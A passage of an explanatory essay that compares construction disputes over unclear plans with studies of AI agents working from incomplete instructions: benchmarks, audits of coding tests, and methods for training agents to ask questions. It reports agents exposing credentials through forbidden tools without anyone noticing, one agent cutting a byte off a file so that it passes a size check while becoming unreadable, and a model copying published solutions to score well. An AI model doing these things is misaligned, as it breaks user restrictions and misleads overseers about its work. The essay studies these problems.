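Judge Bush (2008), in *Metric Construction Co., Inc. v. The United States*, held the Corps liable both for the wrong weights and for the misleading reply. The two sides had agreed that the leaks cost Metric $2,100,340. She attributed 90% of that to failed joints, and 70% of the failed joints to the bowed beams:

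$2,100,340 × 0.9 × 0.7 = $1,323,214.20

The result is less exact than it looks. The 90% came mainly from the roofer's estimate, and the 70% roughly matched a survey of some of the beams several years later.

The government also wanted to show that the second roof, which had no problem with bowed beams, leaked in the same way. Bush excluded this evidence because the government had not given proper notice of the argument and no expert had studied it. She added that bowed beams could have caused the first roof's leaks even if something else caused the second's. That is correct, but similar leaks in the second roof would still have been some reason to doubt that the beams caused most of the damage to the first.

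The drawings were wrong before anyone asked, so the reply was only part of what cost the government $1.3 million. But the Corps sent it when the problem was visible and the roof was not yet on. Bush noted that the Corps could have stated clearly that it would not investigate, or suggested that Metric do so. With either reply, Metric would have known that nobody had checked. In a log like the ones Navigant studied, RFI 173 would count as answered.

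### When to infer, ask or stop

AI developers give their models broadly similar advice about unclear instructions, but a builder who chooses wrongly can lose money. A builder can safely fill a gap when any competent builder would fill it in much the same way and the result is clearly what the documents call for, as with the fitting at the manhole.

The builder has to ask when filling the gap means making a design decision that belongs to somebody else. In Memphis, for example, a different steel connection might have looked just as strong but could have changed how the frame behaved in an earthquake. Neither Caddell nor its subcontractor had anyone on the project qualified to judge that, and Futey found that they could not "fill in the blanks". If the gap is an obvious contradiction, the builder has to ask before it bids.

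A question protects the builder only if it identifies the problem and the builder then acts sensibly on the reply. RFI 173 identified the problem by attaching the tolerances. Metric had a weaker case that it acted sensibly on the reply, which could be read as a warning to check the frame. Bush called the Metric president's reading of it reasonable "although not unassailable". Metric had also contacted the beam manufacturer, which expected the curve to settle, and this helped its case.

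Stopping usually means pausing one part of the work. The builder at the clinic must not disturb the old foundation until it has given notice, but it can carry on with the walls.

Spearin stopped work. Repairing the sewer would have cost an estimated $3,875, but he refused to resume unless the government paid for the damage and either made the sewers safe or accepted responsibility for any future flood. After fifteen months of investigation and letters, the Secretary of the Navy cancelled the contract. The Supreme Court held that Spearin's refusal was justified, because the plans had failed, it was unsafe to continue, and the government had denied all responsibility. He recovered $81,180.86 in unreimbursed spending and $60,000 in lost profit. If the Court had accepted the government's argument that he should have repaired the sewer and carried on, he would have received $7,907.98.

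## AI agents given incomplete instructions

Nobody keeps a log of change orders for AI agents, so to see how gaps in instructions affect an agent's work, researchers take a task with complete instructions, make part of them ambiguous or remove it, and run both versions. For *AM-Bench*, Huang and colleagues did this with 48 tasks, such as setting permissions on a shared directory, transcribing a recording and reporting on a website's access logs. Each task has one full version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous or missing. They ran each of five models three times on every version in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

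### One meeting, three sets of instructions

In one task, an agent must find three times for a customer meeting across several time zones and draft the invitation. Two of its seven tools are traps that it doesn't need for the task. One opens a "readiness profile" with private account information, and the other exports a "validation packet" that contains protected credentials. The versions below differ mainly in the information the agent gets about these two tools.

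| Version | The request | Description of the packet tool |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Bans tools that expose credentials, protected profiles or validation packets | Exports protected credentials and "is not needed" |
| Ambiguous constraint | Bans "clearly credential-bearing or secret material", but asks the agent to decide whether it needs the profile | Gets the packet "used to complete the final submission" |
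| Missing constraint | Says to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful" | Gets "the complete validation packet for this task" |

Huang and colleagues scored runs under every version against the full instructions. A run counts as complete if the agent produced the required files and took the required steps, and as compliant if the log shows no breach of the restrictions. A successful run is both complete and compliant. An agent that opens the packet therefore fails under all three versions, however good its invitation is.

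### Unfinished work, extra searching and broken rules

The last column gives the average number of tokens, the units of text that a model processes, in each run.

| Version | Complete | Compliant | Success | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 106,900 |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 126,700 |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 119,500 |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181,100 |
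| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166,000 |
| Ambiguous constraint | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 125,900 |
| Missing constraint | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138,100 |

Unclear goals cut completion by 57.2 percentage points, averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions. The agents seldom did damage in these runs. When the goal was missing, 80% of runs ended with the work unfinished and no rule broken, sometimes because the agent had stopped to ask what it was supposed to do.

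Unclear context lowered completion by 51.3 points, nearly as much as unclear goals did, and added about 66,600 tokens per run, an increase of 62%. The agents probably used many of those tokens to find and compare possible sources. Huang and colleagues looked more closely at the model GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness. It consulted a distracting source in 75% of runs with unclear context and in 1% of runs with full instructions.

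Unclear constraints lowered completion by only 2.1 points but lowered compliance by 73.0 points. Agents obeyed the restrictions almost every time when they had full instructions. On 33 tasks that offered both kinds of forbidden tool in every version, the GLM-5.3 pairing exposed sensitive data in 0 of 99 runs with full instructions, 56 of 99 with ambiguous constraints, and 98 of 99 with missing constraints.

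A user who checks only the finished work would not notice these breaches. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote an access-log report in twelve runs, across two harnesses, with either full instructions or ambiguous constraints. All twelve reports were byte-for-byte identical, but the agent broke the access rules in five of the runs.

Agents succeeded less often when information was missing than when it was ambiguous, whether it concerned goals, context or constraints. We would expect this if the agents were guessing, because an ambiguous request still includes the right reading among the possible ones. The results of repeated runs also suggest guessing. With full instructions, a given model and harness succeeded on a task in all three attempts 67% of the time and at least once 85% of the time. With an ambiguous goal, the figures were 11% and 40%, so getting the intended result depended much more on luck.

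Success with full instructions did not predict success with incomplete ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the two highest success rates of the five models on the full tasks but the two lowest across the incomplete versions. DeepSeek's V4 Flash had the highest success rate across the incomplete versions, at 24.8%. However, this ranking partly rewards guessing, because nobody answered the agents' questions and an agent that stopped to ask was usually scored as a failure.

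### Rules that the agents had not seen

The test's design largely explains the zero in the last row of the table. In the meeting task, the version with missing constraints drops the ban and also invites the agent to use any validation material that appears useful. A temporary office worker given the same note and a folder marked "complete validation packet" would probably open it too. The result shows that agents don't infer a rule they haven't been given, but it is poor evidence that they are careless.

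Ambiguous constraints are a fairer test because a ban on secret material still applies. Agents complied in fewer than half of those runs. But even in those runs, the tool's description says the packet is for completing the submission and doesn't warn that it contains credentials.

The scores for unclear goals also need to be read with caution. An agent asked to "pick a suitable summary" of a file completes the task only if it submits the number of lines, because the full version of the task specified a line count. A well-written paragraph about the file's contents counts as incomplete. The scoring also checks the steps an agent takes. In one of the access-log runs, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a report that passed its checks, but it failed the task because it had skipped the required step of listing the tools and had opened a preview dashboard instead. Some incomplete versions of other tasks leave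 out the instruction to list the tools, so part of the fall in completion may come from agents skipping steps they were never told to take.

Each run also had a 300-second limit, which cut off 9.5% of the runs with ambiguous context and 3.9% of those with full instructions. This limit matters less because excluding those runs barely changes the comparison.

The gaps are artificial. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the incomplete versions, Huang and colleagues reviewed them, and the tools include deliberate distractions. The experiment can therefore show the effects of different gaps, but not how often people leave them.

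*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) also supports the finding about boundaries, using a different experimental design. Its 69 families of tasks involve running live software systems and are all based on real incidents. The instructions vary in how clearly they state the intention, the target and the possible extent of the damage, while the safe action stays the same. Five widely used agent set-ups acted on the wrong target mainly when the instruction left the target unclear. Hints about how far the damage could spread had little effect on their actions.

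### Harmless, divergent and fatal gaps

Some gaps do no harm because the agent can fill them from its surroundings. *LHAW* identifies them with software that deletes one or two pieces of information from a well-specified task and runs the shortened version several times. A gap is "outcome-critical" if every attempt fails, divergent if some attempts succeed and the results vary, and harmless if every attempt reaches the same successful result.

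The software produced 233 shortened versions of the instructions for 13 office tasks in a simulated software company. Of these, 146 (63%) had fatal gaps, 54 (23%) had divergent gaps and 15 (6%) had harmless gaps.

The other 18 had become new tasks. Suppose a user wants a list of customers aged 18 to 34 but asks for all customers. An agent that lists every customer has followed its instructions but produced the wrong list. It had no reason to hesitate, because the request was complete and clear. A test that checks only for signs of confusion will miss such gaps.

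The software chooses what to delete using ratings of how critical each piece of information is and how hard it would be to guess, so the 63% does not estimate how many everyday omissions are fatal. The office tasks were also difficult even with full instructions. Given those instructions and three attempts, each of the five models failed between 31% and 46% of the tasks, so some of the "fatal" gaps may be in tasks that the agents would have failed anyway.

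Gaps in coding tasks were less serious. In a sample of 100 shortened tasks, chosen to be representative, 31 gaps were fatal, 34 divergent and 35 harmless. This may be because the existing code contains much of what a request leaves out, such as function names and the usual way of handling errors.

An agent's success also depends on what kind of information the user leaves out. On tasks that required outside tools, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded every time with full instructions. Its success rate fell to 37% when a constraint was missing, 41% when a data source was missing and 42% when part of the goal was missing, but only to 92% when background knowledge such as jargon was missing. *LHAW* calls only this last kind "context", whereas Huang and colleagues also count data sources as context. Their finding that unclear context does serious harm is therefore compatible with *LHAW*'s finding that it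 does little.

The two studies differ on whether vague wording is better than none. *LHAW* reports that replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" could be especially harmful because agents made confident but wrong assumptions, whereas deleting the detail might prompt them to ask. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, agents gained nothing by noticing a gap because they received no answers. The researchers estimate that with full answers, missing goals would have ended up doing less harm than ambiguous ones.

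*LHAW* tested models that are now several generations old, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models can probably work out more of the missing details from their surroundings, but being more capable would not help them with the list of customers.

### Good answers to a different question

Research agents, which search the literature and write long reports with citations, have the same difficulty with requests that look complete. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* first examined what people leave out of their queries. Three junior researchers used such an agent for two weeks and reworded their queries whenever an answer disappointed them. Of 203 reworded queries, 176 added information missing from the original. The most common addition, in 45% of the 176, was a limit on scope, such as a period, place or population. In 37%, the researchers added a precise technical term, and in 33%, a preference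 about the answer. The study included only queries whose first answer was unsatisfactory, so 176 out of 203 is not the rate at which research queries in general lack information.

The study then removed the same kinds of detail from queries in three benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and gave three agents both the original and edited queries. The table covers the largest set of queries, with all of that detail removed. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the answer meets the needs expressed in the original query.

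| Agent | Score, full query | Score, stripped query | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.84 | 0.33 | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 0.61 | 0.22 | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |

The citations remained as accurate as before, so a user with an incomplete query would receive a properly sourced report that was partly about something else. One original query was about using nebulised tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after a tonsillectomy. When the tonsillectomy was left out, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

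It is hard to blame the agent for this, because the shortened query is still a sensible medical question and a librarian might not have suspected that anything was missing either. In other cases, little was missing. The answer to a query about how methotrexate treats "moderate-to-severe" eczema still earned full marks after those words were removed. The 74% to 93% of runs in which the agent showed no sign of noticing include both kinds of case, as well as queries so vague that the agent should have seen the problem.

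In three of the four types of shortened query, agents that stated an assumption lost more quality than those that noticed nothing. Agents may state assumptions mostly when a query is so incomplete that the answer would have been poor anyway, so this doesn't show that stating them is harmful. The scoring also penalizes asking questions. When GPT-5.4 replied with a question, it had not yet written a report, so some of its fall from 0.61 to 0.22 presumably comes from questions that a real user could have answered.

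### What people type

Real requests to coding agents are much shorter than the ones in most tests. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) examined the opening requests of 718 coding sessions. In 88% of them, the user described the problem or feature and added at most a minor detail such as a link or a date. Only 7% of the tasks in two leading coding benchmarks gave so little detail. A typical request might ask the agent to fix a server crash on empty input without saying how the server should handle that input.

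To measure the effect of missing information, Kim and colleagues rewrote 381 benchmark tasks with the same casual style and as little information as real requests. Across seven models, the average success rate fell from 46.8% to 40.4%. The drop is meaningful but small considering how much information the rewrites removed.

Most of what people leave out did not matter. Steps for reproducing a bug and details of the user's computer made no measurable difference, perhaps because an agent can run the program and observe what happens. Stating how the program should behave raised success on bug fixes by 8 percentage points, and giving the reason for wanting a new feature raised success by up to 7. Only the user knows these things, and just 5% of real requests included them.

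However, the opening request doesn't always contain all the instructions. *SWE-chat* (2026), the source of the 718 requests, sorts sessions by how the user behaved. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal and meticulously corrects the agent's work. Such a user may start with a one-line request and supply the rest of the specification by objecting to the results. People who changed their minds partway were rarer, accounting for 4.6% of the "vibe coding" sessions, in which users leave the code largely to the agent. This is one of the few figures that separate a change of mind from a gap in the original request, a distinction that Indiana's code for scope changes often blurs.

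The people in these sessions may not be typical. *AgentLogs* (2026) points out that developers had to install a recording tool and save its logs with their code, which limited the sample to a few hundred projects and favoured sessions that went well. People whose vague requests failed are probably underrepresented.

### How many task descriptions have gaps

Audits of coding benchmarks provide the closest equivalent to a change-order rate for AI agents. In these benchmarks, an agent receives a description of a problem in a real program and writes a fix, which is then checked with hidden tests. The tests usually come from the programmers who originally solved the problem, so they reflect those programmers' intentions in detail. An auditor can compare the tests with the description to find what the description left out.

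Gaps in task instructions have remained after several rounds of checking. For *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that many of the original descriptions allowed several valid interpretations, while the tests covered just one. When OpenAI later audited 138 of the 500, it still found faults. It recommended a successor, *SWE-Bench Pro*, but withdrew that recommendation in 2026 after estimating that about 30% of the successor's public tasks were also broken.

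*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) records the faults found in those 731 public tasks. People had written the task descriptions specifically for agents and included a list of requirements. Software and 23 engineers checked the tasks, and the table lists each faulty one once, under its main defect.

| Main defect | Tasks | Share of 731 |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require something the instructions never state | 141 | 19% |
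| The instructions contradict the tests | 15 | 2% |
| The instructions give away the solution | 22 | 3% |
| The tests check too little | 34 | 5% |
| The grading software or environment is faulty | 247 | 34% |
| Other | 21 | 3% |
| No repair specific to the task | 251 | 34% |

Dan and colleagues repaired or discarded 480 tasks, or 66%, but that figure would greatly exaggerate how often the instructions failed, just as a raw count of change orders does. About half of the 480 had problems with the grading. Gaps in the instructions, shown in the first two rows, account for 156 tasks, or 21% of all tasks.

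Most of these gaps were small. In one task, the instructions told the agent to fall back on the name of an application's folder. Two agents followed this instruction and reported "Sample.app", but the test rejected their answer because the original programmers had removed the ".app" ending and expected "Sample". Adding one sentence to the instructions fixed the task. Most of the other repairs also supplied a single exact value, wording or order of items. Dan and colleagues then gave each revised description to an engineer who had seen neither the original nor the solution, and accepted the revision only if the engineer's program passed the hidden tests.

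On the 642 tasks that remained, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4%, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 99.1% and GPT-6 Astra solved 96.9%. The newest models fail very few of these tasks when the instructions and grading are sound. The best pass rate OpenAI cites on the original 731 tasks is 80.3%, but the difference can't be attributed to better instructions alone. Dan and colleagues also repaired the grading and dropped 89 tasks, the models may differ, and some earlier scores were inflated. One leading model had copied published solutions from the internet on 351 tasks, and only 237 of those results held up after the researchers blocked access.

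Other audits report different rates, largely because they count different things. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which reviews the same 731 tasks behind the 30% estimate, software judged 27.4% of the tasks broken and engineers judged 34.1% broken. Both figures include tasks whose tests check too little, which is not a gap in the instructions. OpenAI's reviewers also excused ambiguity that an agent could resolve by studying the nearby code.

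In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had two language models judge whether every reasonable fix for a task would pass its tests. The models judged that some reasonable fixes would fail for 35% of the *SWE-Bench Pro* tasks and 23% of the *SWE-bench Verified* tasks. One example task is to stop a date field from crashing when somebody enters an enormous year. The description doesn't specify what the field should return instead, but the test accepts only the text "0-0-0". The models did not see the rest of the program, so they may have counted some details as open that the surrounding code would have settled. This may partly explain why their 35% is higher than Dan and colleagues' 21%.

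Aggarwal and Hu checked whether these details were causing the failures by having a language model loosen the tests. They regraded 2,186 failed fixes, and 61% passed. Some of those may have been bad fixes that passed only because the tests were weaker, since 29% also passed when the model had to loosen tests that neither judge had faulted. Still, the difference suggests that many agents had solved the problem in the description and failed on something it didn't mention.

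It is also debatable whether the description or the test is at fault in such cases. Aggarwal and Hu blame the test for demanding too much, while Dan and colleagues usually repaired the description. As with Indiana's constructability problems, how a problem is classified determines whose mistake it appears to be.

Even newly written tasks can have gaps. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang et al., 2026) describes one in *DeepSWE*, a benchmark of tasks written from scratch with the aim of avoiding weak tests. In that task, the user could direct output to a file, but the description did not make clear whether the file's name could contain a colon. The reference solution allowed for it and many agents' programs did not. No test checked this, so the agents' scores were unaffected, but a user whose file name contained a colon would have run into the problem.

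Yao and colleagues also examined 4,487 solutions that had passed the tests on five benchmarks and found that 34.4% violated a requirement of the task. They did not count a solution as wrong if they traced the problem to an unclear description. One agent had to save a compressed file smaller than a given one, but the test compared only the sizes. The agent cut the last byte off its file, which made the file small enough to pass but impossible to open.

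## When AI agents notice a gap and ask about it

An agent can only ask about a gap it has noticed, and agents miss most of what a document leaves out. *SLR-Eval* (2026) measures this with design proposals from seven open-source software projects, including Linux and Python. Anyone proposing a major change to one of these projects first writes a specification, and the maintainers criticise the draft in public until they settle on a final version. An agent receives the first draft, the existing code and the project's earlier proposals, then lists the draft's faults and how to fix them. The researchers compare its list with the faults the maintainers found.

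Omissions made up 58.0% of those faults. The 23 agents found 22.8% of the omissions on average, a lower rate than for ambiguities, inconsistencies or designs that wouldn't solve the problem.

One of the 58 proposals concerned Kubernetes, software that distributes programs across a group of computers. Suppose two jobs each need four graphics processors, and only four exist. If each job takes two, both wait forever. To prevent this, the proposal was to start all the parts of a job together or not at all. It also let users divide an application into several groups, but it didn't specify whether one group could start if there was no room for another. Nothing in the text looks wrong, so a reader has to imagine the system running to find the omission, much as a builder might notice a missing power supply only when scheduling the electrician.

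The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest effort setting, scored 0.447 out of 1 across all types of fault and fix. *SLR-Eval* presents this as a large gap between agents and human experts, but no individual expert took the test. The average discussion had 15 reviewers and 94 comments, so the score compares one agent with a whole group. A single maintainer might also score well below 1. An agent also gets no credit for a valid criticism that the group missed. Agents probably notice fewer faults in ordinary use, though, because most users tell them to build something, whereas the researchers told them to look for faults.

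More effort sometimes helps. Opus 5.5 scored only 0.274 at a lower effort setting that cost $0.47 per proposal, about a tenth as much. But GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 did slightly worse at higher settings, partly because they made more suggestions that contradicted the maintainers' decisions.

An agent that notices a gap also may not be able to fill it. When agents correctly identified a fault, their proposals met only 47% of the criteria for fixing it. The maintainers' fix isn't always the only good one, but the low score is still a reason for an agent to ask even when it has an answer in mind.

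### How often agents ask, and about what

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on incomplete office tasks in a simulated company. The models could question a simulated user who knew the missing facts. Each model ran 100 sessions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23, and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

Those models date from late 2025. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests newer ones as agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different personalities. The users left out requirements mostly on tasks that called for information. On those tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model asked in more than 5%. The benchmark's tasks differ too much from the earlier ones to show whether models now ask less than they did a year ago, but asking is clearly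 still unusual.

How often an agent asks also depends on its harness, the software around the model. In *AM-Bench*, agents requested information in 26.6% of runs in the NullClaw harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in the other three. Request rates varied more between harnesses than between models. A company can therefore change how often its agent asks by changing the harness, without retraining the model.

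Huang and colleagues also estimated that answering those requests would have raised completion on tasks with unclear goals by 15.4 percentage points, about a quarter of what the agents had lost. Answers would have done little to stop agents from breaking restrictions, which makes sense because an agent that doesn't know a file is off limits has no reason to ask about it.

AI agents often ask about something other than the missing requirement. Of the 609 questions in *PersonaCUABench*, only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out. Another 53% were about something the user had already stated, and 23% had nothing to do with any requirement. By comparison, the researchers who read Wisconsin's RFIs judged about 12% of them unjustified, though they used a different test.

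Agents often failed to meet an omitted requirement even after asking about it. On information tasks, they met the requirement they had asked about in 10 of 33 cases, compared with 61% of the time when the same requirements were in the request from the start. Part of the difference may come from the simulated users, who didn't always give full answers. On tasks that called for an action, agents met the requirement after asking in 14 of 20 cases.

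Agents can also stop asking too soon. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) studied agents that turn a user's question into a database query, and found that they often submitted the query while several things were still unclear. Making them ask more questions improved the results considerably, but with diminishing returns. Agents told to ask ten questions asked about 9.5 on average. Of these, 4.8 were about real ambiguities, 2.9 were about things that didn't matter, and 1.8 were questions the user couldn't answer.

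Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in only 3%, even though GPT-5.2 asked questions much more often. The gap probably has more to do with other differences between the models than with the quality of their questions, as Gulati and colleagues acknowledge it might. They suggest that better questions matter more than frequent ones, but by their own account GPT-5.2's questions were more specific. It would ask whether to use the first quarter of the fiscal year or of the calendar year, while Claude would ask what format the user wanted.

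### When the answer arrives

Suppose an agent spends thirty steps building a table for a quarterly report and then learns that the user meant fiscal quarters. Asking at the second step would have saved most of that work. To measure how quickly an answer loses its value, Gulati and colleagues took 84 of the shortened tasks from *LHAW* and turned off the agents' ability to ask questions. They supplied the missing fact in a message written as if the user had just remembered it.

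The message arrived 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through the task, measured by the number of steps the same model took with full instructions. Each model attempted each task three times under each condition. The table shows the share of cases in which at least one attempt succeeded. "Tool tasks" are short jobs that use outside software, and an "input" is a source of data.

| Missing fact | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Full instructions |
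|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool tasks | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Input, tool tasks | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Goal, coding tasks | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Input, coding tasks | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Constraint, coding tasks | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

On tool tasks, learning the goal 10% of the way through was almost as good as having it from the start. Most of the benefit was gone by 30%, and all of it by 70%. Supplying missing inputs lost its value more gradually and still helped somewhat until about halfway, perhaps because an agent can find some inputs by looking around.

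The samples are small. The goal figures for tool tasks come from 18 combinations of task and model, so the fall from 0.78 to 0.39 means 7 successes instead of 14. With four models, those combinations could cover as few as five tasks. Supplying an input halfway through a tool task gives 0.36 against 0.33, a difference of about one success in 28. Tool tasks also take only 6 to 20 steps, so an answer "at 10%" arrives at about the first or second step.

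Gulati and colleagues explain the decline with a simple model. If a fact is worth *V*(0) at the start, its value at a later time *t* is at most

*V*(*t*) ≤ *V*(0) × (1 − *C*(*t*)),

where *C*(*t*) is the share of the work already committed to a guess. They define *C* as a share of the steps taken so far, but every step may depend on the goal, which would make an answer worthless after a single step. The formula works better if *C* is a share of the whole job. Knowing the goal from the start raised success on tool tasks by 40 points. If every step depended on the goal, *C* would be 0.3 after 30% of the job, and the answer could still be worth up to 28 points. It was actually worth 10. Either the early steps matter more than the later ones, or agents are bad at changing course when they learn that they guessed wrong.

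The study's abstract goes further and says that any answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer. The coding results contradict this. Agents that learned of a missing constraint 90% of the way through a task succeeded in 0.68 of cases, compared with 0.56 for agents that never learned of it. For a missing goal, the figures were 0.71 and 0.46. The clearest sign of harm in the table is for missing inputs on tool tasks, where success fell from 0.33 to 0.25, a difference of about two cases in 28. Elsewhere, the researchers conclude that there is no sharp point after which an answer becomes useless.

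Late answers probably help more with code because an agent can go back and edit a file. But the coding figures may exaggerate how well late answers work, because some coding tasks took a single step with full instructions. On those tasks, the messages labelled 10% and 90% both arrived at the first step.

The office tasks add little, because agents seldom succeeded at them even with the full goal, when the success rate was 0.20. They do show that late information led to wasted work, which success rates don't measure. When the missing fact arrived 90% of the way through a task, up to 21.7% of the agent's earlier steps had been unnecessary, compared with none when it arrived at 10%.

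In the sessions where agents could ask questions, the first question came on average 43% of the way through for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Claude. Gulati and colleagues consider this much too late for questions about goals. However, those sessions used the office tasks, where the timing of goal information made no reliable difference. The evidence that agents need this information early comes from the tool tasks. A cautious reading is that an agent should confirm the goal before it starts work, since asking early takes no more effort than asking later.

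### When a question is worth asking

Whether to ask at all depends on three quantities. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, *L* the cost of acting on a wrong guess, and *c* the cost of the question. Guessing costs *pL* on average and asking costs *c*, so the agent should ask when

*pL* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c*/*L*.

Navigant's rough figure for handling one RFI was $1,080. The other amounts in this table are invented.

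| Question | Cost of asking | Cost of a wrong guess | Ask if the chance of being wrong exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does this column go? | $1,080 | $54,000 | 2% |
| Which of two door handles? | $1,080 | $2,000 | 54% |
| Fiscal or calendar quarters? | 2 minutes | 60 minutes | 3.3% |
| Blue or green bars in the chart? | 2 minutes | 3 minutes | 67% |

The builder should ask about the column even when 95% sure, but should choose a door handle without asking if the contract allows it. An RFI costs hundreds of times as much as the two minutes of a user's time that an agent's question takes, but most of the agent's mistakes also do far less damage than a builder's. The threshold for asking depends on the ratio between the expense of asking and the damage from a mistake, so the agent and the builder end up with similar thresholds.

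The rule holds only if the answer is certain to solve the problem. If the answer solves it with probability *q*, the agent should ask when *pqL* > *c*. If *q* is 0.3, roughly the success rate of well-aimed questions on information tasks in *PersonaCUABench*, the threshold for the quarterly report rises from 3.3% to 11%. The reply about the warehouse roof in Utah did not solve the problem, and that was expensive.

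The rule also counts only mistakes that matter. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline with different arrival times. Asking when the user needs to arrive could settle the choice, while asking which airline they prefer would reveal something about them but wouldn't help the agent choose.

#### Two hundred agents

Suppose one person runs 200 agents and each asks three questions that take two minutes to answer. Answering all 600 would take 20 hours, more than a working day, even if every question passed the test on its own.

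In eight hours, the person can answer 240 questions at two minutes each. When agents have more questions than that, answering one means leaving another unanswered. If the least valuable of the best 240 questions would save 15 minutes of rework, an agent whose question would save only six minutes should guess, even though answering it would take only two. But a single agent can't make this comparison, because it doesn't see what the other 199 are asking. A coordinator has to rank the questions, or at least tell each agent how busy the user is.

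Waiting makes the problem worse. If the person answers questions in the order they arrive, the last agent to ask waits through 20 hours of answering, and either sits idle or continues on a guess. On building projects, delays in replying also seem to depend largely on how many people are available to answer.

Asking is more worthwhile if the agents are doing similar work. If all 200 need to know which quarters the company uses, one answer serves them all, and three shared questions take six minutes instead of 20 hours. Guessing is also riskier, because copies of the same model are likely to make the same wrong guess. If a mistake wastes an hour for each agent, it wastes 200 hours when all of them make it, so a two-minute question is worthwhile even if the chance of being wrong is only 0.02%.

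The weak point in the rule is *p*, because an agent can try to estimate how likely its guess is to be wrong only if it has noticed the gap. If it hasn't, it acts as if *p* were zero, and no value of *L* is large enough to make it ask. For unnoticed gaps, the agent needs a habit that doesn't depend on doubt, such as showing the user a plan before starting or confirming every deletion.

### Training models to ask

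Instructions alone may not be enough to teach a model when to ask. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, prompted a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to decide for itself whether to ask for clarification on questions about financial tables. Some questions were ambiguous, such as a request for an operating loss figure when the table listed one for 2018 and another for 2019. The model asked for clarification more often on clear questions (41.0%) than on ambiguous ones (32.9%).

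Their training method, CIGAsk, rewards two things separately. The reward for *when* to ask is +0.3 if the model asks about an ambiguous query, and −0.3 if it fails to ask about an ambiguous query or asks about a clear one. Answering a clear query directly earns nothing extra. The reward for *how* to ask depends on how much the user's reply helps a second, unchanging copy of the model predict the correct answer:

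gain = log *P*(correct answer, with the reply) − log *P*(correct answer, without it).

If the reply raises that probability from 25% to 50%, the gain is log 2, or about 0.69. The gain is roughly zero when a vague question gets no useful reply.

After training, the model asked for clarification on 87.3% of ambiguous queries and 26.0% of clear ones, a large improvement. But only about 16% of the queries in this dataset were ambiguous. In 100 queries, the model would therefore ask for clarification on about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones, so about 60% of its questions would be unnecessary. A user might well tell it to stop asking. The test also involved answering questions about documents, which is simpler than carrying out a task in many steps.

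CLEAT applies something close to the rule for asking. During training, it pauses the agent partway through a task and runs several copies from that point. Some copies ask a particular question, and the others continue without asking it. The value of the question is how much better the copies that asked do on average, minus any penalty for asking. This is *pL* − *c* in the notation above, except that the copies that didn't ask can still ask something later. A small second program learns to predict this value, and the finished agent asks only when the prediction is above zero.

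The same question can gain or lose value during training. An agent that has learned to look up a booking gains less from asking about it, while one that has learned to use the answer gains more. CLEAT therefore repeats the comparison throughout training. Using the small model Qwen3-4B, it had the highest average score in all ten test settings, and it beat the next best method by 13.2 percentage points on a travel-planning test. When the researchers removed the second program, the agent still did better than the original model, so training had improved the agent itself.

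Neither method deals directly with questions that users can't answer. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) accounted for such questions when they trained CLARITI, a model that questions the user before a separate coding agent starts work. A user who reports a bug can usually say what web address appears in the error message, but not what the internal state of the cache manager was. The training rewards CLARITI for asking about information that affects success and that the full bug report contains.

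On 500 shortened bug reports, the coding agent fixed 36.8% of the problems when CLARITI asked the questions, matching its results when GPT-5 asked them. CLARITI asked an average of 3.0 questions per report, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5. If each question takes a user two minutes to answer, CLARITI would save them about four minutes per bug.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that information about the error itself, such as the message a program prints when it crashes, was more strongly linked to success than a description of how the program should behave. They argue that what users most often leave out is therefore not what agents most need, but the study's figures conflict. Its table lists error information as missing from 65% of badly described problems and expected behaviour from 33%, while the text reverses the two. If the table is right, users most often leave out the error information,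 which is what agents most need.

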